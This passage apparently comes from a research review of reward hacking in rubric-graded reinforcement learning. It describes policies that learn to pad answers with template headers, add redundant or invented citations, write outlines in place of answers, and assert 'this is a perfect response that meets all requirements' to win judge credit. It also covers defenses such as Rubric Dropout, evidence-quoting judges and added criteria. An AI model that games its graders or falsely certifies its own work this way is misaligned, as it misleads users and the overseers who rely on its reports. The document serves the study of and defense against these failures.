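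By then the answers were mostly what Yang and colleagues call template scaffolding, meaning repeated headers and placeholder lists that satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. In science, every late answer hit the length limit. Yang and colleagues don't count the templates or measure how much of the reward came from them, so their only evidence linking the templates to the falling score is their reading of the answers and which criteria failed.

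They also measured the policy's *entropy*, which is how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A policy choosing between two words has an entropy of 0.69 if the odds are even and 0.33 if they are 90 to 10. Over steps 300 to 600 of the science run, entropy averaged 0.295 under ordinary training and 0.347 under the modified training described below. The medical runs showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Low entropy is consistent with a policy settling into a template, but it doesn't directly measure how similar the answers are. Repetitive text is also easy to predict, so a few answers that repeat themselves heavily could lower the average. Comparing the layouts of answers to different questions would be a better test.

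### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the answer meets. A template that satisfies a generic criterion therefore earns no reward for it on steps where that criterion is left out. The judge checks the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra compute. Evaluation uses every criterion.

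GRPO compares the 16 answers to a prompt with one another, so the software must drop the same criteria for all of them. Suppose two answers each meet the first three of six equally weighted criteria and fail the rest. If the software scored one answer on the first three criteria and the other on the last three, they would get 1 and 0, and GRPO would reinforce the first even though both are equally good. They always tie when scored on the same criteria, so Yang and colleagues draw one selection of criteria per prompt at each step.

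On average, this leaves the incentives the same and only adds noise. Before GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, dropping a share $f$ of the criteria multiplies each answer's expected lead over the group average by $1-f$. If the software drops each criterion independently, the variance of that lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is how far the answer's verdict on it exceeds the group's average. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria with a weight of 1. With half the criteria dropped, both have an expected lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The first answer keeps its whole lead or loses all of it. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of tricks that depend on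 one criterion, though they call it an intuition and not an established mechanism. By the same reasoning, dropout should do less against a template that satisfies many criteria at once.

The table shows the reference judge's average score over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy size | Medicine: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
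| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gain from dropout was 7 points, for the 8-billion-parameter policy in science. Even there, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were nearly the same with and without dropout, so stopping at the best checkpoint would have worked about as well, although a developer would need a reference judge to find it. The advantage of dropout remained when Yang and colleagues extended the largest policy's runs to two passes through the data. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none.

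The medical gains are less certain than the largest policy's gains in science. Yang and colleagues ran most settings only once, but they repeated one medical run, in which they trained the 4-billion-parameter policy with half the criteria dropped. The first run scored 26.2 and the second scored 23.1, which is no better than training on the full rubric. Differences of two or three points could be chance.

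The results by criterion support the idea that dropout preserves substance. At step 600, the training judge accepted close to 90% of criteria both with and without dropout. But dropping half the criteria raised the share that the reference judge accepted from 48.7% to 52.3% in medicine and from 46.0% to 53.4% in science. In medicine, the share rose from 31.3% to 44.0% for criteria about fitting the answer to the user's context but hardly changed for those about communication. In science, it rose 14 points for criteria that require a comparison and about 4 points for those that require an example.

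Dropping criteria at random works poorly when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward the same heading, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes the whole incentive only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the 2.8-point gain came from the setting where repeated runs differed by about 3 points. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which the sampled answers differ most, scored 1.2 points below ordinary training in medicine. It may have concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was already learning to exploit.

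### Rewriting the rubric during training

Dropout can only remove criteria, so it can't penalize empty headings if no criterion mentions them. Other methods change the rubric as the policy changes. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods of this kind, which compare sampled answers and turn the differences into new criteria. It argues that these comparisons often pick up incidental differences, and that the rubric keeps growing because the software adds criteria without fixing flawed ones.

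CARE instead compares the policy's highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a good example answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. For each criterion the policy's answer met, a judge decides whether it did so in substance, as the example did, or by exploiting the wording. If the judge finds an exploit, it rewrites the criterion or adds one that forbids the trick, and any answer that breaks the new rule gets zero reward. If it finds none, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion. That difference can favor either answer, so the example doesn't limit how good the policy's answers can become.

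In training runs on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, CARE was the only method whose win rate against the GPT-4.1 examples kept rising over 300 steps. Li, Song and colleagues didn't compare it with dropout, and 300 steps may be too few to reveal a late decline, since the reference score in Yang and colleagues' medical run didn't peak until about step 240. CARE also needs a reliable example for every prompt and an extra comparison at every step. If the judge is biased toward tidy formatting, the new criteria could carry the same bias.

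A rubric can also be repaired before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a bad answer that still gets full marks, such as one that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. Once a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric until the answer loses credit. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. This method finds only the tricks that the attacking model produces, whereas CARE can respond to whatever the policy does.

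## Padded and invented citations

A grader can reward citations without checking the sources. Suppose an answer states that regular exercise lowers blood pressure and already cites four good trials. A *redundant citation* adds a fifth trial that supports the claim but provides no new information. An *unsupporting citation* points to a real study that doesn't back the claim, such as one about exercise and sleep. An *invented citation* points to a study that doesn't exist. Readers can often spot a redundant citation from the answer alone and can find an invented one by searching a library catalog, but they have to read the source to detect an unsupporting one.

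A grader that only counts references would reward padded and invented citations. The evidence conflicts on whether people and LLM judges prefer answers with more citations.

### Do readers want more citations?

In the spring of 2025, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues let visitors to the Chatbot Arena website put questions to two anonymous models with web search and vote for the better answer (*Search Arena*, 2025). They collected about 12,650 votes and used a regression, like the one for style in Chatbot Arena, to estimate how features of the answers related to winning. Answers with more citations won more often (a coefficient of 0.21), and so did longer answers (0.33).

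For about 800 conversations, a language model split each answer into claims, compared them with the cited web pages, and labeled each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. In a regression predicting which of two answers would win, the coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Leading by one unit on the regression's scale in either type would give an otherwise equal answer about a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Where citations were irrelevant, the models had cited loosely related pages, made up a connection, or drawn an inference that departed slightly from the source.

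Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may sway voters, but stress that their analysis is correlational. Longer answers have more room for citations, and the paper's main text mentions no control for length in this regression. Citations may also reflect a more thorough search. One model won 63.9% of its comparisons with a large search setting and 57.6% with a medium one. If citations simply accompany length or thoroughness, supporting and irrelevant citations could have similar coefficients even if voters ignored both kinds.

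Hou and colleagues got a different result from experts. They analyzed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, and 169 by PhD-level annotators from ResearchQA. Both groups could open the cited sources. The regression held length and unique content fixed and separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is

$$D=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

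where $p_i$ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2. If it cites each of them twice, the count doubles but the diversity is still 2. If it cites eight sources once each, the diversity rises to 3.

For SciArena, the table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation. Values in parentheses are not statistically significant.

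| Judge | Diversity | Number of citations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 |
| Skywork Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) |

The researchers preferred more varied sources but fewer citations. The LLM judges preferred variety more strongly and disagreed about the number of citations. Skywork, the only one of the four judges trained specifically as a reward model, had by far the strongest preference for fewer citations.

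The experts in the ResearchQA data also favored diversity (+11.7) and fewer citations (−6.5). They favored diversity more than the LLM judges did, so the judges' stronger preference for diversity in SciArena may be specific to that dataset. The experts also favored longer answers by 21.4 points, about twice as much as any LLM judge did, although length made no significant difference to the SciArena researchers. These estimates are much less precise because they come from only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models.

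### Why the studies disagree

Part of the conflict may come from what each study counts. Hou and colleagues hold diversity fixed, so extra citations in their analysis mostly repeat sources that the answer already uses. Search Arena's regression has no separate term for diversity, so an answer that cites eight different pages just has a high citation count. Voters in both studies could like additional sources and dislike repeated references to the same ones. Adding Hou and colleagues' two effects roughly estimates the effect of raising both features by one standard deviation. The total is about −2 points on SciArena and +5 on ResearchQA, so the combined effect isn't consistent even among experts.

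The two arenas also produce answers differently. On SciArena, both models work from the same retrieved papers, so citing more of them doesn't show a better search. In Search Arena, each system does its own searching, so the number of citations may reflect how much it found. Answers there averaged roughly four to seven citations, depending on the type of question. Readers may welcome the first few citations and be annoyed by the thirtieth, but both regressions fit straight lines, so they would not show this.

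The voters also had different tasks. Search Arena's visitors asked their own questions, mostly about everyday matters, and may have had little reason to check a source, while SciArena's researchers were evaluating scientific writing. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could add redundant or irrelevant citations to otherwise identical answers and show both versions to both kinds of reader.

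A reward model trained on votes like Search Arena's could learn to reward irrelevant references, while one trained on researchers' votes might penalize long strings of them. None of the four LLM judges significantly favored more references when source diversity was held constant, so they don't appear to reward the number of references alone. They could still reward padding with many different sources.

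Hou and colleagues also tested whether LLM judges notice damaged references. They altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles made all four judges less likely to choose the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong past years reduced the preference more than future years did, even though only future years are visibly impossible. Swapping links between references, so that they no longer matched the titles, reduced the preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two judges. The judges could not open the links, so they would presumably also struggle to catch a well-formed reference to a nonexistent paper.

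The experts also penalized answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Their chance of choosing an answer fell by 10.1 points for each standard deviation of mismatch, while no LLM judge showed a significant effect. Checking for these mismatches takes no outside knowledge, so a program could easily add this penalty to a reward.

### A reward for citations, term by term

Some developers reward citations directly. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes an open 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes long reports with citations. Its main reward comes from rubrics that a language model revises during training, and smaller rewards cover formatting, searching and citations.

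The policy marks each cited claim with the identifiers of the text snippets it found, so software can check that a cited snippet exists. To compute the citation reward, the software first splits the report into claims and scores each one on two measures:

- *Recall* is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. A claim without a citation gets 1 if the LLM judge decides it needs none, and 0 otherwise.
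- *Precision* is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation gets 1.

The claim's score, $f$, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, as in FORK with equal weights, or 0 when both are 0.

The full reward is

$$R_{\text{cite}}=0.6\,\bar f+0.4\,v$$

where $\bar f$ is the average over all claims and $v$ is the share of distinct cited identifiers that match a real snippet. If the report cites nothing, $v$ is 0.

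Suppose a report makes four claims. Claim A cites a snippet that fully supports it, so $f=1$. Claim B cites a different snippet that supports half of it, so recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and $f\approx0.67$. Claim C needs a citation but has none, so $f=0$. Claim D is common knowledge and has no citation, so $f=1$. The average is 0.67, both identifiers are valid, and the reward is $0.6\times0.67+0.4=0.80$. Changing one thing at a time gives the following rewards:

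| Change to the report | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Claim A cites three more snippets that support it | 0.80 |
| Claim C cites an irrelevant snippet | 0.80 |
| Claim C cites a snippet that the judge accepts as partial support | 0.90 |
| Claim D cites an irrelevant snippet | 0.65 |
| Four new sentences each restate a snippet and cite it | 0.90 |
| Claim A also cites an identifier that doesn't exist | 0.67 |

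Redundant citations neither raise nor lower this reward. The judge evaluates a claim's snippets together, so it may miss an irrelevant snippet next to a good one. If a claim would otherwise score 0, adding a citation that doesn't support it can't lower the score, and may raise it if the judge is lenient. Adding the same citation to a claim that needed none lowers the reward considerably.

Adding sentences that are easy to support is the most reliable way to increase the reward, because each one raises the average whether or not the reader needs it. Shao and colleagues mention one such exploit, copying retrieved text word for word to increase citation precision, and say their evolving rubrics can detect and penalize it.

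The penalty for an invented identifier shrinks as valid citations are added. One invented identifier among three lowers the reward by 0.13, and one among twenty lowers it by 0.02. The separate format reward gives credit for including at least one citation, but no extra credit for more.

The effect of these incentives on training depends on the weight of the citation reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which follows DR Tulu's approach, gives citation quality a weight of 0.2 in the total reward and the rubric a weight of 0.5. Raising the citation reward from 0.80 to 0.90 therefore adds 0.02 to the total, the same as meeting another 4% of the rubric by weight.

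### What happened to DR Tulu's citations

Reinforcement learning made DR Tulu's citations more accurate. On a benchmark of scientific literature questions, citation precision rose from 65.3 after supervised fine-tuning to 90.5 after reinforcement learning, and recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. A Gemini model judged the benchmark, while GPT-4.1-mini was the judge in training, so the gain isn't limited to the training judge's scores. The gain is also evidence that this training didn't fill reports with citations that don't support their claims.

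It is less clear whether the citation reward caused the improvement. Shao and colleagues used it for the first 650 of 4,000 steps, then switched it off because the reward had stopped improving and the extra calls to the judge slowed training. They turned it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance was dropping. They also compared training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the reward. The model scored 86.4 on the literature benchmark with it and 86.7 without it, although citation precision and recall make up half of that score. Both runs started from a model already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so the comparison can't show the effect of that early training.

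The published citation counts cover only finished systems, so they can't show whether training increased the number of citations. On the literature benchmark, DR Tulu averages 35.8 citations per report, compared with 28.1 for GPT-5 with search, 79.6 for OpenAI's Deep Research and 8.6 for Gemini 3 Pro with search. Relative to length, DR Tulu cites about 50% more often than Deep Research. Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed procedure built on a Claude model, cites even more often, with 61.2 citations in reports of similar length to DR Tulu's, so frequent citing evidently doesn't require DR Tulu's reward.

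One of DR Tulu's published reports, on how a particular mutation in the CACNA1A gene causes disease, cites 14 snippets about 38 times. It cites one snippet six times for nearly the same statement, that certain mutations in the gene cause migraine with ataxia. Many citations are short sentences placed after the point they are meant to support. For instance, in a list of proposed experiments, a cited reminder of what the gene encodes follows a suggestion to measure nerve-cell activity. The reminder is probably accurate, but it isn't evidence that the experiment would settle the question.

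The citation reward favors this sort of text, since a sentence restating a snippet is easy to support. But the system prompt also instructs the model to support every non-trivial claim, and GPT-5 had similar instructions when it wrote many of the example answers for fine-tuning. Counting repeated citations in the fine-tuned model's reports on the same questions would show whether reinforcement learning made them more common.

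### Asking for sources that a model can't look up

DR Tulu can only cite what its search tools return, but a model without search has to produce references from memory. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether post-training (all training after pretraining) makes such models invent more references. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publicly fixing the hypotheses and analysis before testing any model.

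The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concern well-known works, a third concern real works with few citations, and a third ask about works that don't exist, so they have no correct citation. The first analysis used twelve checkpoints, four from each of three families of open models: a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after DPO (Direct Preference Optimization, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers), and a final release. These models went through ordinary post-training rather than rubric training.

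Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. One prompt contained only the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations. Naboulsi checked the references against databases and had an LLM judge with web search review those that the databases didn't confirm. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation, including a later analysis with three more checkpoints:

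| Checkpoints | Question only | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| 9 post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| 4 base models | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| 11 post-trained models | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The gap between the two changes is 47.8 points for the original twelve checkpoints and 41.5 for fifteen, and it appears in all three subject areas. The increase among post-trained models is the more reliable part of the result. The original base models mostly stopped citing anything when asked for citations, so their low rates reflect not following the request more than careful citing. For reasons Naboulsi doesn't know, the added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved much like a post-trained model, inventing citations in 47.8% of answers to the plain question and 71.7% when asked for sources.

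Asking for citations could also raise the rate of invented ones just by making answers longer. To test this, a third prompt asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. The nine post-trained models invented at least one citation in 45.5% of these answers, 28.4 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations.

The analysis as registered gives a difference of only 12.6 points. It accepted every reference that the database check had confirmed, but a hand check of 20 such confirmations found that only 12 were right. Naboulsi then had the judge review 6,852 more references, which gave the larger figure. Both figures are well above the 5-point threshold set in advance for attributing the effect to the request for citations.

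The measure exaggerates how much less reliable each citation becomes, because it counts an answer as containing a fabrication if even one of its citations is invented. If each citation had an independent 40% chance of being invented, 40% of answers with one citation would contain a fabrication, compared with 78% of answers with three. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, holding the number of citations fixed cut the odds ratio between base and post-trained models from 6.75 to 2.28, so much of the effect is associated with citing more.

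### Whether a reward caused the inventions

Invented citations rose about as much, in relative terms, on questions about well-known works as on questions about real but obscure ones, where they went from 4.8% of answers in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase invention most for obscure works, because a model probably can't recall the reference but an invented one would look plausible. With twelve checkpoints, the odds ratio for the predicted extra increase was 1.09 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), but the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance was 83% and the odds ratio fell to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction.

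The failed prediction weakens the case for a targeted strategy more than the case for a crude reward. A grader that credits any reference would reward invented ones on every kind of question, so we would expect a broad increase.

The timing is a stronger objection to blaming a grader. Compared with the base models, the odds of an invented citation were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times as high both after preference training (DPO) and in the final releases. Most of the increase came while the models were learning to imitate example answers, before the stages that compare or score their own output. Preference training may therefore have added to the habit, but it didn't start it. Citation counts followed a similar pattern in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which averaged 0.26 citations per answer before post-training, 0.89 after fine-tuning, 1.37 after DPO and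 1.41 at the end.

To see whether a careless grader would favor these answers, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four surface features: the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the authors' names and the publication venues looked. The features did not include whether the cited works existed. On answers from a different model family, the preference model favored the post-trained model's answers over the base model's 85.8% of the time. This fell to 51.6% when both answers had the same number of citations, and Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewards quantity.

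That second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything, and the preference model chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48. Plausible-looking details may matter too, but 48 pairs are too few to tell. The experiment shows only that such a grader can exist. The description mentions no human votes or reward model from actual training, and the LLM judges in Hou and colleagues' study didn't simply favor more citations.

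In another experiment, a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model could tell the model's invented citations from its real ones on new questions. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. A classifier trained to separate true from false general statements did no better than chance on the same task. The activations carry information related to invention, which might help in building a detector, but this doesn't show that the model knows a reference is fake.

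The measurements have serious weaknesses. One person, Naboulsi, labeled all the examples used to validate the judge. In the main validation sample, the judging process found 78% of the invented citations, and 78% of those it flagged really were invented. Partway through the study, the share of reviewed references that the judge called invented rose from 37% to about 50%, and it never fell back. Tests found no sign that this shift differed between training stages, and no significant difference between prompts over time, but they had limited statistical power. Court cases were especially hard to check because the judge couldn't search the main case-law database. The differences between groups are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. The judge never used the label for real works that fail to support a claim, so the results concern only invented citations. They also don't cover commercial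 models or models with search.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. Instruction-following alone could explain the main result, since a post-trained model will supply references on request even when it can't verify them. The prompt for longer answers rules out length as the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out instruction-following. The two explanations can also overlap in rubric training, where a presence-based criterion such as "cites at least two studies" would reward both following the instruction and inventing citations if the judge didn't look the studies up.

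Separating the possible causes of padded and invented citations would require retraining copies of the same model with different graders, one that credits any reference, one that ignores references, and one that looks each reference up. The third copy would also show how much of the problem a simple check can prevent.

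## Answers that declare their own success

Some policies have learned to earn credit by writing that their answer is correct, complete or compliant with the instructions. This is called *self-certification*, and it works on a judge that accepts the assertion without checking the rest of the text. It is easier than adding a citation, which at least names a work that someone could look up.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe work at Meta to train Llama 4 Maverick, one of the company's open models, on requests with many separate requirements for tone, format, length and content. Early in their experiments, the model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The judge gave these answers high scores they didn't deserve. Mahmoud and colleagues cite this as an early sign of reward hacking in rubric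 training.

An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise, so a line declaring success could raise the reward from 0 to 1 by leading the judge to overlook one missed requirement. The judge's instructions also asked for an overall verdict on whether the answer satisfied all requirements, and the policy's lines read much like that verdict. But the policy never saw those instructions, so training may simply have reinforced whatever wording happened to work, without the policy having inferred how its answers were judged.

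Policies trained with the all-or-nothing reward averaged 58.1% on the paper's benchmark, compared with 53.6% for policies rewarded for the share of criteria met. The benchmark counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, which favors the all-or-nothing reward.

### A trained judge and two new criteria

He and colleagues first trained a better judge. Experts assessed sample answers on each criterion and explained their verdicts. For example, if a user wanted trail names in bold, italics and underlining, headers that were only bold failed. The researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. Its agreement with people, measured by an F1 score with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the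 first stage and 0.728 after the second. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723. These figures measure overall agreement, so they don't show how well the trained judge resists self-praise.

The paper supports this with one pair of answers. A user asked for a dragon-themed birthday invitation with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the original judge wrote the invitation, announced a total of five exclamation points, and then kept rewriting the invitation to meet the limit until the text broke off. The policy trained with the better judge wrote the invitation once, without commentary, but used ten exclamation points.

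The other repair was to add two criteria to every rubric. The first is that the response must be free of artifacts such as "very verbose self-evaluation". The second is that the last sentence must be complete, which helps because answers with repeated self-checks tend to reach the length limit before they finish.

The evidence is again a single pair of answers. A kindergarten teacher wanted up to five jokes about numbers, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. Without the new criteria, the policy added a note after each joke on which requirements the joke met. It then wrote that about half the jokes involved fruit and vegetables, although four of the five did, and repeated the set over and over. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped, but all five involved fruit or vegetables.

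He et al. say the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is qualitative, since they don't count how often the habit appeared with and without the criteria. The benchmark score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but that gain reflects the whole training process, not just the added criteria.

The all-or-nothing reward probably made the new criterion more effective. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria plus one against self-praise, all weighted equally, and the score is the fraction met. An honest answer that meets six of the ten and contains no self-praise scores 7/11, or 0.64. If the answer also falsely claims success and the judge wrongly credits it with three more criteria, it fails the one against self-praise but still scores 9/11, or 0.82. Under the all-or-nothing reward, both versions score 0, and so does any other answer with self-praise if the judge enforces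 that criterion.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) also wrote criteria in response to the exploits they observed. Their "defense rubrics" penalize behaviors such as sycophancy. Criteria against self-praise need careful wording because some remarks about an answer are useful. "The next part derives the formula" helps readers find the derivation, but "this derivation is complete and correct" doesn't help them. A ban on all self-assessment would also penalize an honest warning that the answer may be wrong.

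A more capable judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained with judges that reason before scoring learned to combine inflated self-assessments with other tricks. A larger judge still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the pattern.

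### How common the habit can become

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues counted such claims during training on RubricHub's science questions. They compared two ways of preparing a student model for rubric training. In both, a larger teacher model sees the rubric, while the student sees only the question.

In the first method, supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes complete answers and the student learns to reproduce them. In the second, *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer itself. At each token, the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them by minimizing

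$$\sum_t D\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,r,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ is the rubric, $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far, and $D$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher assigns a probability of 60% to "so" and 30% to "therefore", the student learns from both probabilities, whereas a written example would contain only the word the teacher sampled.

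Both students then went through the same kind of rubric training, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Software searched their answers for phrases that mention the rubric or describe the answer's own correctness, structure or length. At step 600, it flagged 75.2% of answers from the student that began with fine-tuning and 1.7% from the student that began with distillation.

One statistical physics question asks for a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution for particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. The fine-tuned policy's answer describes a derivation that it never gives. It states that it is "at least 7000 words long", that each section is clearly labeled, and that it "meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it full marks. The length claim is almost certainly false, since 7,000 words would take about 9,000 tokens and the judge could process only 8,192 at once. The other policy's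 answer contains actual formulas and states the distance constraint, but it scored 0.648.

By this point, the rubric also no longer provided much guidance. In 41.2% of the groups of eight answers from the fine-tuned policy, all eight had a perfect rubric score, so only other terms in the reward, such as length penalties, could distinguish them.

### Judges that must quote evidence

The training judge returned only "true" or "false" for each criterion, so it never had to identify the text that earned the credit. Wang and colleagues regraded the flagged answers with the same judge model under stricter instructions. The judge could not give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone, and it had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. Software then removed the credit if the quotation was missing or contained only a heading or a request for an answer.

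| Preparation before rubric training | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

In the first run, 3,082 of 4,096 answers were flagged. The rest kept their original scores, so the flagged answers must have lost an average of about 0.57 each. Nearly all of this loss came from the judge's new verdicts, which lowered the overall score to 0.422. The software's checks lowered it by only another 0.018. But having to find quotations may have affected the verdicts too, by making the judge more careful.

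The small drop in the second row is weak evidence about the quality of the 98.3% of answers that were not regraded. Regrading the other 1.7% could lower the average by at most 0.017, even if every one of them fell from full marks to zero.

In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini judged every answer to a set of held-out questions. It had to copy its evidence exactly from a numbered line of the answer, and a script checked the match. With a 7-billion-parameter student, policies that began with distillation scored 0.829 and those that began with fine-tuning scored 0.815. With a 3-billion-parameter student, the scores were 0.735 and 0.682. Distillation's lead was far smaller than in the regrading, but the two tests used different answers and judges, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

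GPT-4o-mini may also have been too lenient, since in Fan and Yoon's test it often gave credit for content that had been deleted. Wang and colleagues let the judge take away credit only when it was highly confident that the answer had substituted a surface claim for substance. This protects a good answer that contains a boastful sentence, but it lets doubtful cases through. The judge could also skip the quotation when grading qualities of the answer as a whole.

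Even an exact quotation shows only that the text exists. If a criterion asks for a derivation, one with a wrong sign can still be quoted as evidence, and the judge still has to notice the error. Wang and colleagues used the stricter grading to measure the problem, not as a reward, so their results don't show what a policy would learn if trained against a judge that demands quotations.

### What phrase matching can miss

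A phrase search takes little enough compute to run on thousands of answers throughout training, but it misses claims of success whose wording isn't on its list. It can also flag a sound answer that mentions its own structure, which is one reason the regrading is more informative than the count.

It also misses tricks that don't involve a claim of success. In another run that began with fine-tuning, the policy learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effects on performance, but did neither itself. The judge gave this answer 30 points out of 30, though the published excerpt contains no claim that the answer is correct or complete.

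Wang and colleagues needed a different rule to find these outlines. It flags answers with at least five bullet points that begin with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896, it flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading lowered the run's average score from 0.677 to 0.362. This rule has the opposite weakness, since it can flag legitimate instructions when a user asks how to do something.

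### Why the starting data may matter

Wang and colleagues suggest that the habit may have begun in the teacher's answers. In the run that produced the false claims, the teacher was told to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric. Alongside real content, its answers may still have included remarks about how complete or well organized they were. The student would learn to write such remarks, and rubric training would reinforce the habit whenever the judge took them as evidence. With distillation, the student never practices reproducing the teacher's whole answers, so it may pick up fewer of these remarks.

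This explanation fits how GRPO works, because training can reinforce only what the policy sometimes writes. Suppose each step uses 512 questions with eight answers each. If 1% of answers contain a false claim of success, about 40 of the 512 groups will include at least one, so the judge will have many chances to reward such claims. If only one answer in 10,000 does, such a group will appear less than once every two steps on average. Even a few false claims of success in the example answers could therefore make the exploit much easier to discover.

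In the run that produced outlines, the teacher's instructions were to write a complete answer using the rubric, with no mention of maximizing a score, and the student still learned to exploit the judge. Changing the teacher's instructions may have changed which exploit became common, but it didn't prevent exploitation. Self-praise also seems able to appear without example answers written to satisfy a rubric, since He and colleagues started rubric training from Llama 4 Maverick and saw the habit anyway.

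## Goblins, contrast sentences and dense prose

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company later traced the habit to a training reward, making it one of the few verbal tics in commercial models with a documented cause. Readers also complain about "not X but Y" sentences and prose that packs too much into each sentence. The causes of those habits are still uncertain.

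### The reward behind the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes two investigations. The first followed the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words. Staff found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. They weren't especially alarmed, since a word can become almost three times as common and still be rare.

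The second investigation began with GPT-5.4, when mentions rose more sharply. Many were in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Its instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

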